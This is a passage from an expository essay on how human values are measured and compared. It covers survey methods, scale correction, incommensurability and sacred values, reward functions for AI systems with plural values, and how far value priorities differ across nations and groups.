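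### Other lists

Steven Reiss worked more from data than from theory. According to *Motivation, stress, recovery, and physical activity of teachers*, he and Susan Havercamp questioned thousands of people and used factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways. They arrived at sixteen desires, including eating, physical exercise, vengeance and saving, which they believed everyone has but in different strengths. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* objects that the list doesn't organize these desires into broader groups. The original questionnaire is also long, and *Assessing 16 Fundamental Motives With Fewer Than 50 Items* offers a shorter German one based partly on Reiss's framework.

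Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues began with problems that human ancestors had to solve, such as avoiding attack and disease, making allies, gaining status, finding and keeping a mate, and raising children. Jonathan Haidt and other proponents of moral foundations theory drew on anthropology and evolutionary psychology to look for the intuitions behind moral judgements. Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality-as-cooperation uses game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperation, including helping kin, returning favours and respecting property. It predicts that people everywhere will regard each as morally good.

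| List | Method | Motives | Questions | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Requirements of human life, tested with maps of ratings | 10 or 19 | 21 to 57 | Boundaries between neighbours are arbitrary |
| Reiss | Factor analysis of reported desires | 16 | 128 | Only one level |
| Fundamental social motives | Problems that human ancestors faced | 11 | 66 | Neglects distinctively human aims, such as finding meaning |
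| Moral foundations | Anthropology and evolutionary psychology | 5 | 30 | No principle determines what belongs on the list |
| Morality-as-cooperation | Game theory | 7 | 42 | Neglects moral concerns that have little to do with cooperation, such as purity |

The lists differ partly because they cover different things. Eating is on Reiss's list but does not meet Schwartz's definition of a value, and pleasure is missing from the two moral lists because few people consider it a duty. The remaining differences are largely in how finely each author divides the same desires. Schwartz's security overlaps with Reiss's tranquillity and order, and with Kenrick's self-protection and disease avoidance. Schwartz includes caring for one's family in benevolence, while Kenrick separates care for children from care for other relatives. Whether a list has five items or nineteen therefore depends more on what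 its author wanted to explain than on how many desires people have.

### Four ways to ask

Once there is a list, people can rate the items, rank them, pick the best and worst from small sets, or say how much of one they would give up for another.

In a rating task, respondents score each value separately. Schwartz's original scale runs from −1, for values that a person opposes, to 7, for values of supreme importance. Rating is quick and allows ties, and researchers can add a value without affecting the other scores. But because respondents don't have to choose between values, they can rate all of them as very important, and the researcher then learns nothing about what they would sacrifice.

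Rokeach asked respondents to rank two separate lists of 18 values each, which settles 153 pairwise comparisons per list. Ranking removes differences in how people use a rating scale, because everyone uses each rank once per list. But respondents must rank one value above another even when they hold both equally dear, and they never compare values across the two lists. Schwartz adds that people rarely make such sharp comparisons in daily life, though other psychologists disagree.

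A ranking also leaves out how much more a person values one good than another. Suppose a fourth resident, Dan, has weights of 0.4 for safety, 0.35 for freedom and 0.25 for care. He ranks the three in the same order as Ana, whose weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The town must choose between two plans. The first scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 on the three goods, and the second scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Ana prefers the first plan, by 0.60 to 0.52, and Dan prefers the second, by 0.55 to 0.50.

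Best-worst choice is easier than a full ranking. Respondents see a few values at a time and mark the most and least important. With four values, these two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, all but the order of the middle two. After several overlapping sets, the researcher scores each value by subtracting the times a person marked it worst from the times they marked it best. Julie Lee, Geoffrey Soutar and Jordan Louviere applied the method to Schwartz's values in 2008. The method prevents people from calling everything important, but the scores are still relative, so someone who cares deeply about every value can get the same scores as someone who cares little about any.

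Only a trade-off task measures the weights used in the weighted sum. The researcher describes a loss of 0.1 on safety and asks how large a gain in freedom would make up for it. Ana's answer should be 0.2, because 0.6 × 0.1 equals 0.3 × 0.2, while Dan's should be about 0.11. Each answer gives the ratio of two weights, so two answers are enough for three goods and eighteen for nineteen. However, respondents need concrete amounts to think about, and their answers then depend on how they interpret a loss of 0.1 on safety.

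### Correcting for how people use the scale

Most large surveys use ratings, so researchers have to deal with response styles, which are people's habits of using a scale in a certain way regardless of the question. Some respondents rate nearly everything high, and others stay near the middle. Suppose Eva rates four values 6, 5, 6 and 5, and Finn rates them 4, 3, 4 and 3. Eva rates every value higher than Finn does, but both rate the first and third values one point above the other two.

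Centring removes the difference in level by subtracting each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings:

p_ik = r_ik − r̄_i

Here r_ik is person i's rating of value k, and r̄_i is that person's average rating across the values. Eva's average is 5.5 and Finn's is 3.5, so both end up with +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, which means they have expressed the same priorities.

If Eva really cares more about everything, centring discards that fact. This is acceptable when the aim is to measure priorities, which are relative by definition. Centring does not correct for how widely a person's answers vary. A third person, Gita, who answers 6, 2, 6 and 2, gets centred scores of +2, −2, +2 and −2. She may have much stronger priorities than Eva, or she may just tend to choose extreme answers. Schwartz advises leaving such differences in, assuming they are real, because dividing them out would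 magnify random errors.

Centred ratings can't serve as weights either, because they add up to zero and some are negative. Dividing each rating by the person's total doesn't solve the problem, because it treats the bottom of the scale as a true zero, and a rating of 6 does not mean twice as much as a rating of 3. It gives Eva 0.27 for the first value and 0.23 for the second, and Finn 0.29 and 0.21, a difference in priorities that does not appear when their ratings are centred. Ratings therefore need a few trade-off questions alongside them before they can go into the weighted sum.

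### Questions that suit everyone

Schwartz's original questionnaire asks people to judge abstract nouns as guiding principles in their lives. People with little schooling found this difficult, and the 1994 evidence came only from literate cultures. More concrete questions are a problem too, because the answers shift with current events. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart divided people into materialists and postmaterialists partly by whether they wanted their country to fight rising prices. Harold Clarke and colleagues found in 1999 that replacing this item with "creating more jobs" changed how many people counted as materialists. More people did so under the jobs item when unemployment was high, and under the prices item when inflation was high.

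As a compromise, Schwartz's later questionnaires use short portraits of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents say how much each person is like them, and the questions never mention values. The developers simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The portraits worked better than the abstract list among Black South Africans and twelve-year-old Ugandan girls, although a few values were still hard to tell apart in both groups.

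The choice of questionnaire matters more for individuals than for averages. When Israeli students answered both kinds of questionnaire, the average importance of the ten values followed a very similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.95. For individual students, the correlation between their two scores for a value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident about the order of values in a group, but less confident about any one person's profile.

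### Whether a question means the same everywhere

Centring corrects for people who give high answers to everything, but not for a single question that draws inflated answers in one country. Suppose good manners in a country require people to call themselves modest, and this adds a full point to the country's average for tradition. Centring over ten values then subtracts an extra 0.1 from every value, so tradition still comes out 0.9 too high and the other nine each come out 0.1 too low.

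Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Researchers test for it at three levels. Configural invariance requires the same questions to correspond to the same values in each group. Metric invariance also requires a given difference in how much people care about a value to produce the same difference in their answers in each group. Scalar invariance also requires people who care equally to give the same answer, whichever group they belong to. The modesty example violates only scalar invariance.

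Researchers run the tests by fitting one statistical model to all the groups and measuring how much the fit worsens as they add requirements. Schwartz and Cieciuch did this for the self-transcendence values in the 49 groups, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit. Requiring metric invariance lowered the index from 0.953 to 0.947, within the permitted drop of 0.01, but requiring scalar invariance lowered it to 0.877. The other broad sets of values also failed the scalar test, and self-enhancement came close to passing the metric test only after adjustments.

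Researchers can therefore compare how values relate to age or voting in different countries, with some caution about self-enhancement, but they cannot directly compare the 49 national averages. Schwartz and Cieciuch hold that the order of values within each country remains comparable, but this is not certain, because a question that attracts high answers in one country can also move its value up that country's order. Averages are more comparable across smaller sets of similar countries. In an earlier study of eight Westernised countries, ten of the nineteen values passed the scalar test fully or partly in most of the countries.

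### From stated priorities to behaviour

To address the concern that people might praise values on a questionnaire but ignore them in life, Schwartz and Bardi cite studies from some twenty countries that link stated values to behaviour such as voting, religious observance, consumer purchases and choice of occupation. They also cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who like to present themselves well do not rate values as more important than other people do.

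The links between values and behaviour are real but vary widely in strength. In a sample of 200 Israelis, the correlation between the importance of power and a measure of domineering behaviour was 0.42. Among 3,210 South Africans, tradition was the value most closely related to drinking, with a correlation of −0.18. If both followed a bell curve, about 56% of people who cared more than average about tradition would drink less than average, compared with 50% if there were no link. In some cases, behaviour may instead shape values. Economics students in Israel cared more about power than humanities students did, but their courses may have encouraged this.

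Researchers predict behaviour better when they consider the values an act works against as well as those it serves. Going to church may express tradition, conformity and security at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, so a person's rating of tradition alone is a poor predictor of whether they will go. Bardi and Schwartz reported in 2003 that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviour that expresses them, while benevolence, security, conformity and achievement were only weakly related to theirs. They suggested that social norms partly explained the weaker relationships. Where everyone expects people to help a neighbour, those who care little about benevolence will often help too.

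## Checking whether values can be weighed on one scale

Ana would accept a loss of 0.1 in safety for a gain of 0.2 in freedom, so safety has twice the weight of freedom for her. This inference assumes that she has a single exchange rate between the two, that it is the same at home and at the polling station, and that she is willing to answer the question. Some philosophers doubt that people have exact exchange rates between their deepest values, and psychologists have found that some people react to such questions with outrage.

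### Many goods and no common measure

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, and that no common measure ranks them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), a paper on AI alignment, stresses that Berlin's claim is about values themselves, not people's ignorance of them. Someone who has to choose between liberty and equality may give up something important either way, however much they know. In his essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), Berlin also wrote that human ends are many but not infinitely many, because they must fall within what he called the human horizon. People can therefore understand what others live for without wanting to live that way. Berlin's view fits well with a shared list of desires, but it leaves open whether anyone's priorities amount to a set of weights.

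The lack of a common unit does not rule out weights. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper can still prefer three apples and four oranges to five apples and two oranges, as Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. The weighted sum is in doubt only if people cannot rank some options.

Joseph Raz described such a case in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. It is tempting to call them equally good, but the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out, shows why that doesn't fit:

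1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The same legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The better-paid legal career would then beat the musical one, which contradicts step 3. So the two careers were not equally good.

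The weighted sum cannot reproduce this pattern. If both careers rate 0.60 and the higher salary adds 0.01, law wins.

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks this conclusion is too strong. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang assumes that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on back to Michelangelo. The assumption is plausible for any single step, but applying it repeatedly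 is risky. Since removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap of sand, the same reasoning would imply that a single grain is still a heap.

Some critics of the small-improvement argument explain the pattern by suggesting that one career is better but the person cannot tell which. Wang replies with Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Wang thinks the choice would have stayed hard even if the student could have foreseen exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. John Broome and others suggest that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so the claim that law is the better career may be neither true nor false. Broome's own argument relies on a principle about comparisons to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*,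 go further, arguing that the logic of comparative words guarantees that one of any two careers is at least as good as the other. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject part of their case, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

Researchers can measure priorities without answering this question, because all these views allow for a range of offers over which a person has no settled preference. Suppose Ana refuses to give up 0.1 of safety for less than 0.15 of freedom, agrees for more than 0.3, and cannot decide in between. Safety then counts between 1.5 and 3 times as much as freedom for her. If care for others keeps its weight of 0.1, her weight for safety is between 0.54 and 0.675, and freedom gets the rest. We can say she prefers one option to another only if it rates higher under every weighting in that range. She would then still give up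 0.1 of safety for 0.5 of freedom, but offers of 0.2 and 0.22 would both leave her undecided, although 0.22 is clearly better than 0.2. A range of weights therefore reproduces the small-improvement pattern, which a single set cannot do.

### Four departures from fixed weights

Other patterns of choice depart further from fixed weights. The table describes four of them for someone choosing between safety and freedom.

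| Departure | What it means | Choices that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | No amount of freedom makes up for any loss of safety | The person takes the safer option however slight its lead, and considers freedom only to break ties |
| Threshold | Safety comes first only until there is enough of it | The person trades safety for freedom at ordinary rates down to some level, then refuses every offer |
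| Weights that change with context | Safety counts for more in some situations than in others | The person answers consistently at home and consistently at work, but at different rates |
| Refusal to trade | The exchange itself is wrong | The person rejects every price and is angrier when the price goes up |

Values can be measurable even when people rank them strictly or set thresholds for them. The philosopher James Griffin called these patterns "trumping" and "discontinuity", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both are compatible with measuring each good precisely. Describing the priorities of people who think this way takes a different formula, one that includes a priority rule or a minimum level.

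A strict ranking is easy to confuse with a very large weight. Someone who gives safety a weight of 0.99 and freedom a weight of 0.01 will choose the safer option nearly every time. To tell the difference, a researcher has to offer a choice between a tiny gain in safety and a huge gain in freedom. With those weights, a safety gain of 0.005 is worth 0.00495 and the largest possible gain in freedom is worth 0.01, so the person should choose freedom. Someone who ranks safety strictly first would still choose safety.

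To test for a threshold, the researcher repeats the same trade from different starting points. Suppose Ana gives up 0.1 of safety for 0.5 of freedom when safety starts at 0.8, but refuses when it starts at 0.4. With fixed weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.3 for freedom, she should accept both times, since she would lose 0.06 and gain 0.15. The researcher could make the formula fit her choices by having the safety score fall steeply below 0.4, but the weight alone would no longer show how much safety matters to her.

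A test for the effect of context keeps the amounts the same and changes the setting. If Ana's rate differs between home and work but is stable within each, describing her values takes two profiles. This fits poorly with Schwartz's definition of values as goals that hold across situations, but a researcher who knows which setting matters can use the profile for that setting.

Refusal to trade is the most serious departure. If every weight is positive, adding something good to an offer can only raise its rating. The same is true of strict rankings and thresholds. So if people like an offer less after someone adds money to it, none of these formulas describes their preferences.

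### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that comparing it with ordinary goods is itself wrong. Drawing on Raz, they explain that people who put a price on a friendship show that they are not really friends, so the comparison damages the thing compared.

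The first experiment involved 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and medical care, and nine illegal exchanges, such as sales of votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Average outrage on a seven-point scale was 4.48 for the illegal exchanges and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians were hardly bothered by either kind, so which values are sacred depends on the community. Reading about the illegal exchanges also made liberals and conservatives more willing to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Willingness was about 5.6 out of 7 among those asked just after reading, compared with 4.4 among those asked before.

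In the second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on other hospital needs. This is a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against money. In the other version, he had one liver and two dying boys, which is a tragic trade-off between two sacred things. In the taboo version, outrage averaged 1.51 when Robert quickly chose to save Johnny and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought. In the tragic version, long thought reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. A formula that rates only outcomes cannot explain why people minded how long he took.

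Still, the participants were judging someone else's imaginary decision, and people who condemn a trade-off may make it themselves when they have to. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Some researchers therefore suspect that sacred values are only "pseudosacred", meaning that people will give them up if they are offered enough in return.

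Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this suspicion in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* by surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the study. The researchers used the term "moral absolutists" for those who would not accept a compromise however great the benefit to their people. This group made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

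Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace and a two-state solution. A second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians also gave up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. The other experiments had the same structure, though the added benefit was not always money. In one, it was a life free from the threat of war and terrorism.

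The added benefit made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, as a weighted sum predicts, but it increased absolutists' anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. Both settlers and students showed this pattern, and absolutist refugees also reacted worse to the improved offer. Symbolic concessions softened opposition. Among absolutist students, they cut the odds of intense anger and disgust to 0.52 times the odds under the basic deal. For example, if 30% had felt that way about the basic deal, about 18% would feel that way with the concession. The odds of intense support for violence among settlers fell to a quarter, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell to about half. The evidence was weaker for settlers' average support for violence (one-tailed p ≈ 0.06).

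The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so reassurance about the other side's intentions probably does not explain their effect. Absolutists found a loss on their own sacred value easier to bear when the other side gave up something sacred too, which shows that they did not treat their values as infinitely important in every comparison.

Ginges and colleagues asked about imaginary deals, so they did not observe anyone turning down real money. They also did not randomly assign people to be absolutists, so the absolutists may have differed from the other participants in other ways. A settler may also have taken the offer of money as an insult, which would make the better-paid deal worse for his people's honour, something he cared about. A weighted sum that included honour could then explain his reaction. But researchers who add a new value after every surprising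 result can explain anything, so they would have to measure honour separately and predict in advance which offers will offend.

### What consistent choices prove

The main argument for weights is that people do make these choices. The person in Raz's example takes up one career or the other. A government that leaves a dangerous road without a crash barrier has limited what it will pay to save a life, even if all its ministers say life is priceless.

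A theorem in economics supports this argument. Suppose a person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options they prefer one or are indifferent, and transitive, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. We can then number the options on any finite list so that the preferred option always has the higher number. To do this, we put the options in order, with ties where the person is indifferent, and count up from the bottom. These numbers are a utility function. For goods that come in continuous amounts, the theorem also requires that tiny changes in the goods do not cause sudden jumps in preference. Strict rankings of such goods violate this condition, and no utility function can represent them.

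The theorem shows that a utility function can describe a consistent person who cares about many different goods, because they still behave as though maximising one number. That number need not be a sum of the goods with fixed weights. For example, someone with a safety threshold may trade safety for other goods at a different rate once the threshold is reached. They can still be consistent, and a utility function can describe their choices from a finite list. The numbers only rank the options, so doubling them all, or squaring them if none are negative, would describe the same choices.

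More importantly, the theorem assumes completeness, which Raz and Chang deny. A person who takes the legal career may prefer it, or may have chosen it only because they had to pick something. These two cases look the same in a record of choices until someone offers a small improvement.

People with incomplete preferences need to keep track of what they have turned down. Suppose someone with no preference between music and law gives up a career in music for one in law, and later gives up law for a slightly worse-paid job in music. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she has ended up with a worse version of the career she started with. Defenders of completeness argue that this makes gaps in a person's preferences dangerous. However, she can avoid the loss by remembering her old salary, and the example doesn't show that she secretly has a complete ranking.

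### Reward functions for plural values

Designers of AI systems often assume completeness when they write a reward function, a formula that gives each result a single number for the system to maximise. Wang gives the example of self-driving cars, whose planning software typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use in a weighted sum. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios.

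Chang thinks this approach misrepresents human values. According to *The Parity Model*, the Oxford Faculty of Law's account of her alignment proposal, most AI systems assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Her alternative also lets options be on a par, as two differently qualified job candidates might be. A hiring program built this way could report that the choice was hard and leave it to the people hiring. She told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell in *Ruth Chang* (2026) that current systems do not recognise hard choices and instead force a solution, which may not be the one people want.

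The small-improvement argument shows how weighing values on one scale could go wrong. Suppose half of the people who train an AI career adviser prefer a legal career and half prefer a musical one, so the system learns to score the two equally. A slightly higher salary for lawyers then puts law ahead, and a system that maximises the score will recommend law to everyone.

Spizzirri concludes more generally from Berlin that if values have no single order, no utility function can represent them completely, because a utility function puts all outcomes in one order. Designers could instead have the system keep several separate scores and discard an option only if another scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Spizzirri calls this a real improvement but thinks it only postpones the problem. The system must still choose among the remaining options, and it can do so only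 by using hidden weights, picking arbitrarily or asking a person, which is impractical to do for every decision. Wang adds that this method does not distinguish hard choices from easy ones. In a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, it would discard neither option, because each scores higher than the other on something.

The best reply is that some weightings are unacceptable even if no single one is correct. Anyone can rule out a weighting that favours the cake. Designers can therefore give a system a range of reasonable weightings, as with Ana's range for safety, and let it act whenever all of them favour the same option. People would have to decide only the remaining cases, though nobody knows how many there would be. Wang also thinks the failure to identify hard choices may be solvable, and explores combining several models in an ensemble. If the stakes are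 low, as in choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, the system can pick at random, as a sensible person might.

Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that a single reward function holds everything people value, so Chang and Spizzirri may well be right on that point. Their conclusion still depends on the disputed claim that some options have no complete ranking. Spizzirri limits the argument to systems whose values designers have fixed in advance, and recommends systems that keep revising their values through interaction with people. But these systems still have to act while they revise their values. A car about to hit something has no time to ask its passengers how they weigh their own safety against a cyclist's, so its designers have to choose a weighting beforehand and be ready to defend it.

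## Measuring how far people and nations differ

How alike people's priorities look depends a good deal on how they are measured. Researchers who compare national averages find that most nations rank values in much the same order, but those who compare individuals find wide disagreement within nations. Both findings can be right, because a nation's average can hide most of the disagreement among its people.

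### Three measures and what each can hide

Suppose researchers have asked many people in two countries to rate ten values, and have centred the ratings to correct for differences in how people use the scale. They can then correlate the two countries' average ratings, calculate how much of the variation lies between the countries, or measure how much the two sets of ratings overlap.

To correlate two countries' values, researchers average each of the ten values within each country and check whether the two lists of averages rise and fall together. Averaging hides the differences between individuals. Suppose everyone in one town gives safety, freedom and care weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In a second town, half the residents have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other half have 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The towns have identical averages, so the correlation is 1. But if each town had to choose between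 patrols (safety), a refund (freedom) and home help (care), everyone in the first would choose patrols, while half of the second would choose patrols and half the refund.

The share of variance does take individuals into account. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it divides into a part within countries and a part between them. If two equally large groups have averages d standard deviations apart, and the same spread within each group, each average lies d/2 from the overall mean, so

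share between groups = d² / (d² + 4)

A low share means that knowing someone's country barely helps in guessing their answer. It does not mean that people agree, because the share is also low when two countries are sharply divided in the same way.

The overlap is the area that two bell curves have in common when drawn on the same axis:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. The formula assumes equal spreads and covers one value at a time, so it can miss differences that build up across several values. The table converts some gaps into the other measures. Psychologists conventionally call gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large.

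| Gap between averages (d) | Overlap | Share of variance between groups | Correct guesses of a person's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 14% | 66% |

Random errors in people's answers distort the last two measures. Errors mostly cancel out in a national average, but they widen the spread of individual scores, so groups look more alike than they are. If only 60% of the variance within each country is real, an observed gap of 0.3 means a true gap of 0.39, and the true overlap is 85%, not 88%.

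### The order of values around the world

The best-known evidence of agreement comes from Schwartz and Bardi, who compared average value ratings from 63 nations. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54. Averaging across nations gives a ranking of values called the pan-cultural hierarchy. Benevolence comes first, closely followed by self-direction and universalism. Security, conformity and achievement are in the middle, followed by hedonism, with stimulation, tradition and power at the bottom.

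Most nations come close to this order. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten averages with those of all the other nations in the same set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 nations, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* also reports this order among 3,088 children aged seven to eleven in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand.

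Africa is the main exception. The mean correlation was 0.80 for African teachers and 0.73 for African students, and people in all the Black African samples put conformity first on average and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Some of the African data were poor, but noise doesn't fully explain the difference. African nations correlated at 0.92 (teachers) and 0.94 (students) with the rest of their region, so they largely agreed on a different order. The 13-nation figure doesn't reflect this because its only African sample was of employed White South Africans, who had the highest correlation of all, at 0.97.

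Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common order reflects what societies need. Groups depend first on cooperation among people close to one another, which benevolence supports, and then on motivated, inventive work, which self-direction supports. Groups must also leave some room for self-interest, but pursuing power often harms others, so power ranks last. In the African nations, many people grew up in households of more than ten, where strict rules may have been more useful than independence. The account is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi offer it tentatively, and they devised it after seeing the order it explains.

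A bigger worry is that the questionnaire itself might produce the agreement. Translation is an unlikely cause, since random differences between the 39 language versions would make nations look less alike. The choice of questions matters somewhat more. When Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the questions for each value into two halves, the importance scores from the halves correlated at 0.82 on average, after a correction for length. But both halves came from the same list, so this test would not reveal whether the list's wording makes helpfulness sound admirable and power sound unpleasant in every language.

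Two groups can differ in their values even when their average profiles correlate very highly. The average profiles of teachers and students correlate at 0.93, yet the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers care more about security, tradition, conformity and universalism, and students care more about hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and achievement.

The common order also means that we should compare a single country's ranking with the norm. Teachers in Singapore ranked self-direction fifth of ten values, but they rated it 1.5 standard deviations below the norm for teachers elsewhere. American students ranked power last, as nearly everyone does, but rated it 0.7 standard deviations above the norm. They were more unusual in ranking universalism seventh, which put them 1.7 standard deviations below the norm.

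### How much of the variation lies between countries

In 2010, Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued that differences between nations are much larger than the differences within them. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding more consensus than disagreement between countries and rejecting strong claims that culture determines values. They analysed three datasets, which covered nearly 170,000 people in total and each used a different questionnaire. One surveyed students and teachers from 67 countries, and the other two surveyed representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries around the world. They also ruled out response styles, and the possibility that people rate themselves only by comparison with their compatriots, as explanations for their findings.

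As the two towns show, similar countries may still contain people who disagree, so Fischer and Schwartz also looked at agreement among individuals. Values related to autonomy, relationships and competence were important and widely shared everywhere. Only conformity showed the pattern expected if each culture had its own shared view, which fits conformity's unusual place in the African samples.

Much of the dispute with Inglehart and Welzel may depend on which questions a survey asks. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, published online in December 2025 by the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*, uses data on 243 variables from 147,260 people in 88 countries to calculate how much of the variation lay between countries, larger cultural zones, regions and residential areas. Religious values, sexuality, social capital and beliefs about outsiders varied considerably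 between cultures, while economic values and the qualities that people want in children varied much less. A researcher who asks mainly about religion and sex will therefore find larger differences between cultures than one who asks about ten broad values.

Large samples can also make tiny differences look impressive. *The balance of intrapersonal, interpersonal, and extra-personal values* (2025) compares which values people in Japan and the United States choose. The researchers sorted the values into three groups, concerning oneself, relationships, and the wider world, then counted how many groups each person's choices covered. The average was 2.70 in the United States and 2.62 in Japan. If the two countries did not differ, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But the gap is only 0.15 standard deviations, which means the two countries' scores overlap by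 about 94%.

### Ethnic groups within countries

Countries differ less than people expect, and ethnic groups within a country differ even less. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, studied answers to questions about norms, values and attitudes in 76 countries. Their main measure, F_ST, comes from population genetics and is the share of variance that lies between groups. VoxEU's *Breakdowns of social consensus* illustrates it with two Ethiopian peoples, the Amhara and the Oromo. If two-thirds of each group think children should be obedient, knowing someone's ethnicity doesn't help predict their view, and F_ST is 0. F_ST is 1 if all the Amhara think so and none of the Oromo do, because you can then predict anyone's view from their ethnicity.

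In the 2015 working paper, Desmet and colleagues estimated that differences between ethnic groups account for only 1 to 2% of the variation in values. Differences between countries account for about five times as much. Ethnic diversity and diversity of values were unrelated across countries. The American Economic Association gives Egypt as an example of a country with many ethnic groups but a fairly uniform culture, and Germany as an example of the reverse.

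Even so, in the average country, ethnicity predicted people's answers to 43% of the questions at a statistically significant level, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The figure was over 60% in South Asia, East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but 31% in Western Europe and 17% in Latin America. These results are compatible with the small shares of variance because, with about 1,500 respondents for an average question, a statistical test can detect differences that explain very little about any one person.

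A difference between groups can matter politically even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. Suppose 56% of one group and 44% of another equally large group support a law. Only 1.4% of the variance in support lies between the groups, but they have opposite majorities. If each group votes as a bloc, the vote splits entirely along group lines.

Desmet and colleagues found that civil conflict was more likely in countries where differences in values followed ethnic lines. Neither ethnic diversity nor diversity of values was strongly related to conflict on its own, and diversity of values may even have reduced it slightly. Conflict may also cause some of the overlap between values and ethnicity, since a war can push two groups' views apart. Still, whether disagreements follow group lines is probably more useful for predicting conflict than how much disagreement there is overall.

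### How much groups overlap

In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) argue that psychologists report differences between groups so routinely that readers miss how much the groups have in common. They used answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to compare groups on 22 measures, including Schwartz's ten values, moral attitudes and trust. The average overlap between two countries was 84%. It was about 90% between religious denominations, and 96 or 97% between men and women and between age, income and education groups.

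Some of the gaps behind these averages are very large. The smallest overlap between two countries was 6%, on the morality of personal and sexual matters such as abortion and homosexuality. People in Pakistan were the least accepting, and people in the Netherlands and Sweden the most. On domestic violence, the overlap between Rwanda and Sweden was 28%, although the average person in both countries thought it was closer to unjustifiable than justifiable. On stimulation, one of the values, the oldest and youngest age groups overlapped by only 65%.

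Hanel and colleagues count two groups as more similar than different if they overlap by more than half and their medians are less than half the scale apart. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons, all between countries, failed both tests. But groups must differ a lot to fail, since overlap doesn't fall to 50% until the gap between them reaches 1.35 standard deviations, far more than psychologists call large. The survey also measured each value with a single question, so random errors probably made the groups look more alike than they are.

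In *Leavers and Remainers After Brexit*, Hanel and Wolf used the same method to compare people who voted for and against leaving the European Union, in three British samples totalling 1,809 people. The two sides overlapped by about 90% on average across a range of measures. Even on national identity and prejudice against immigrants, where earlier researchers had stressed the differences, the overlap was above 50%.

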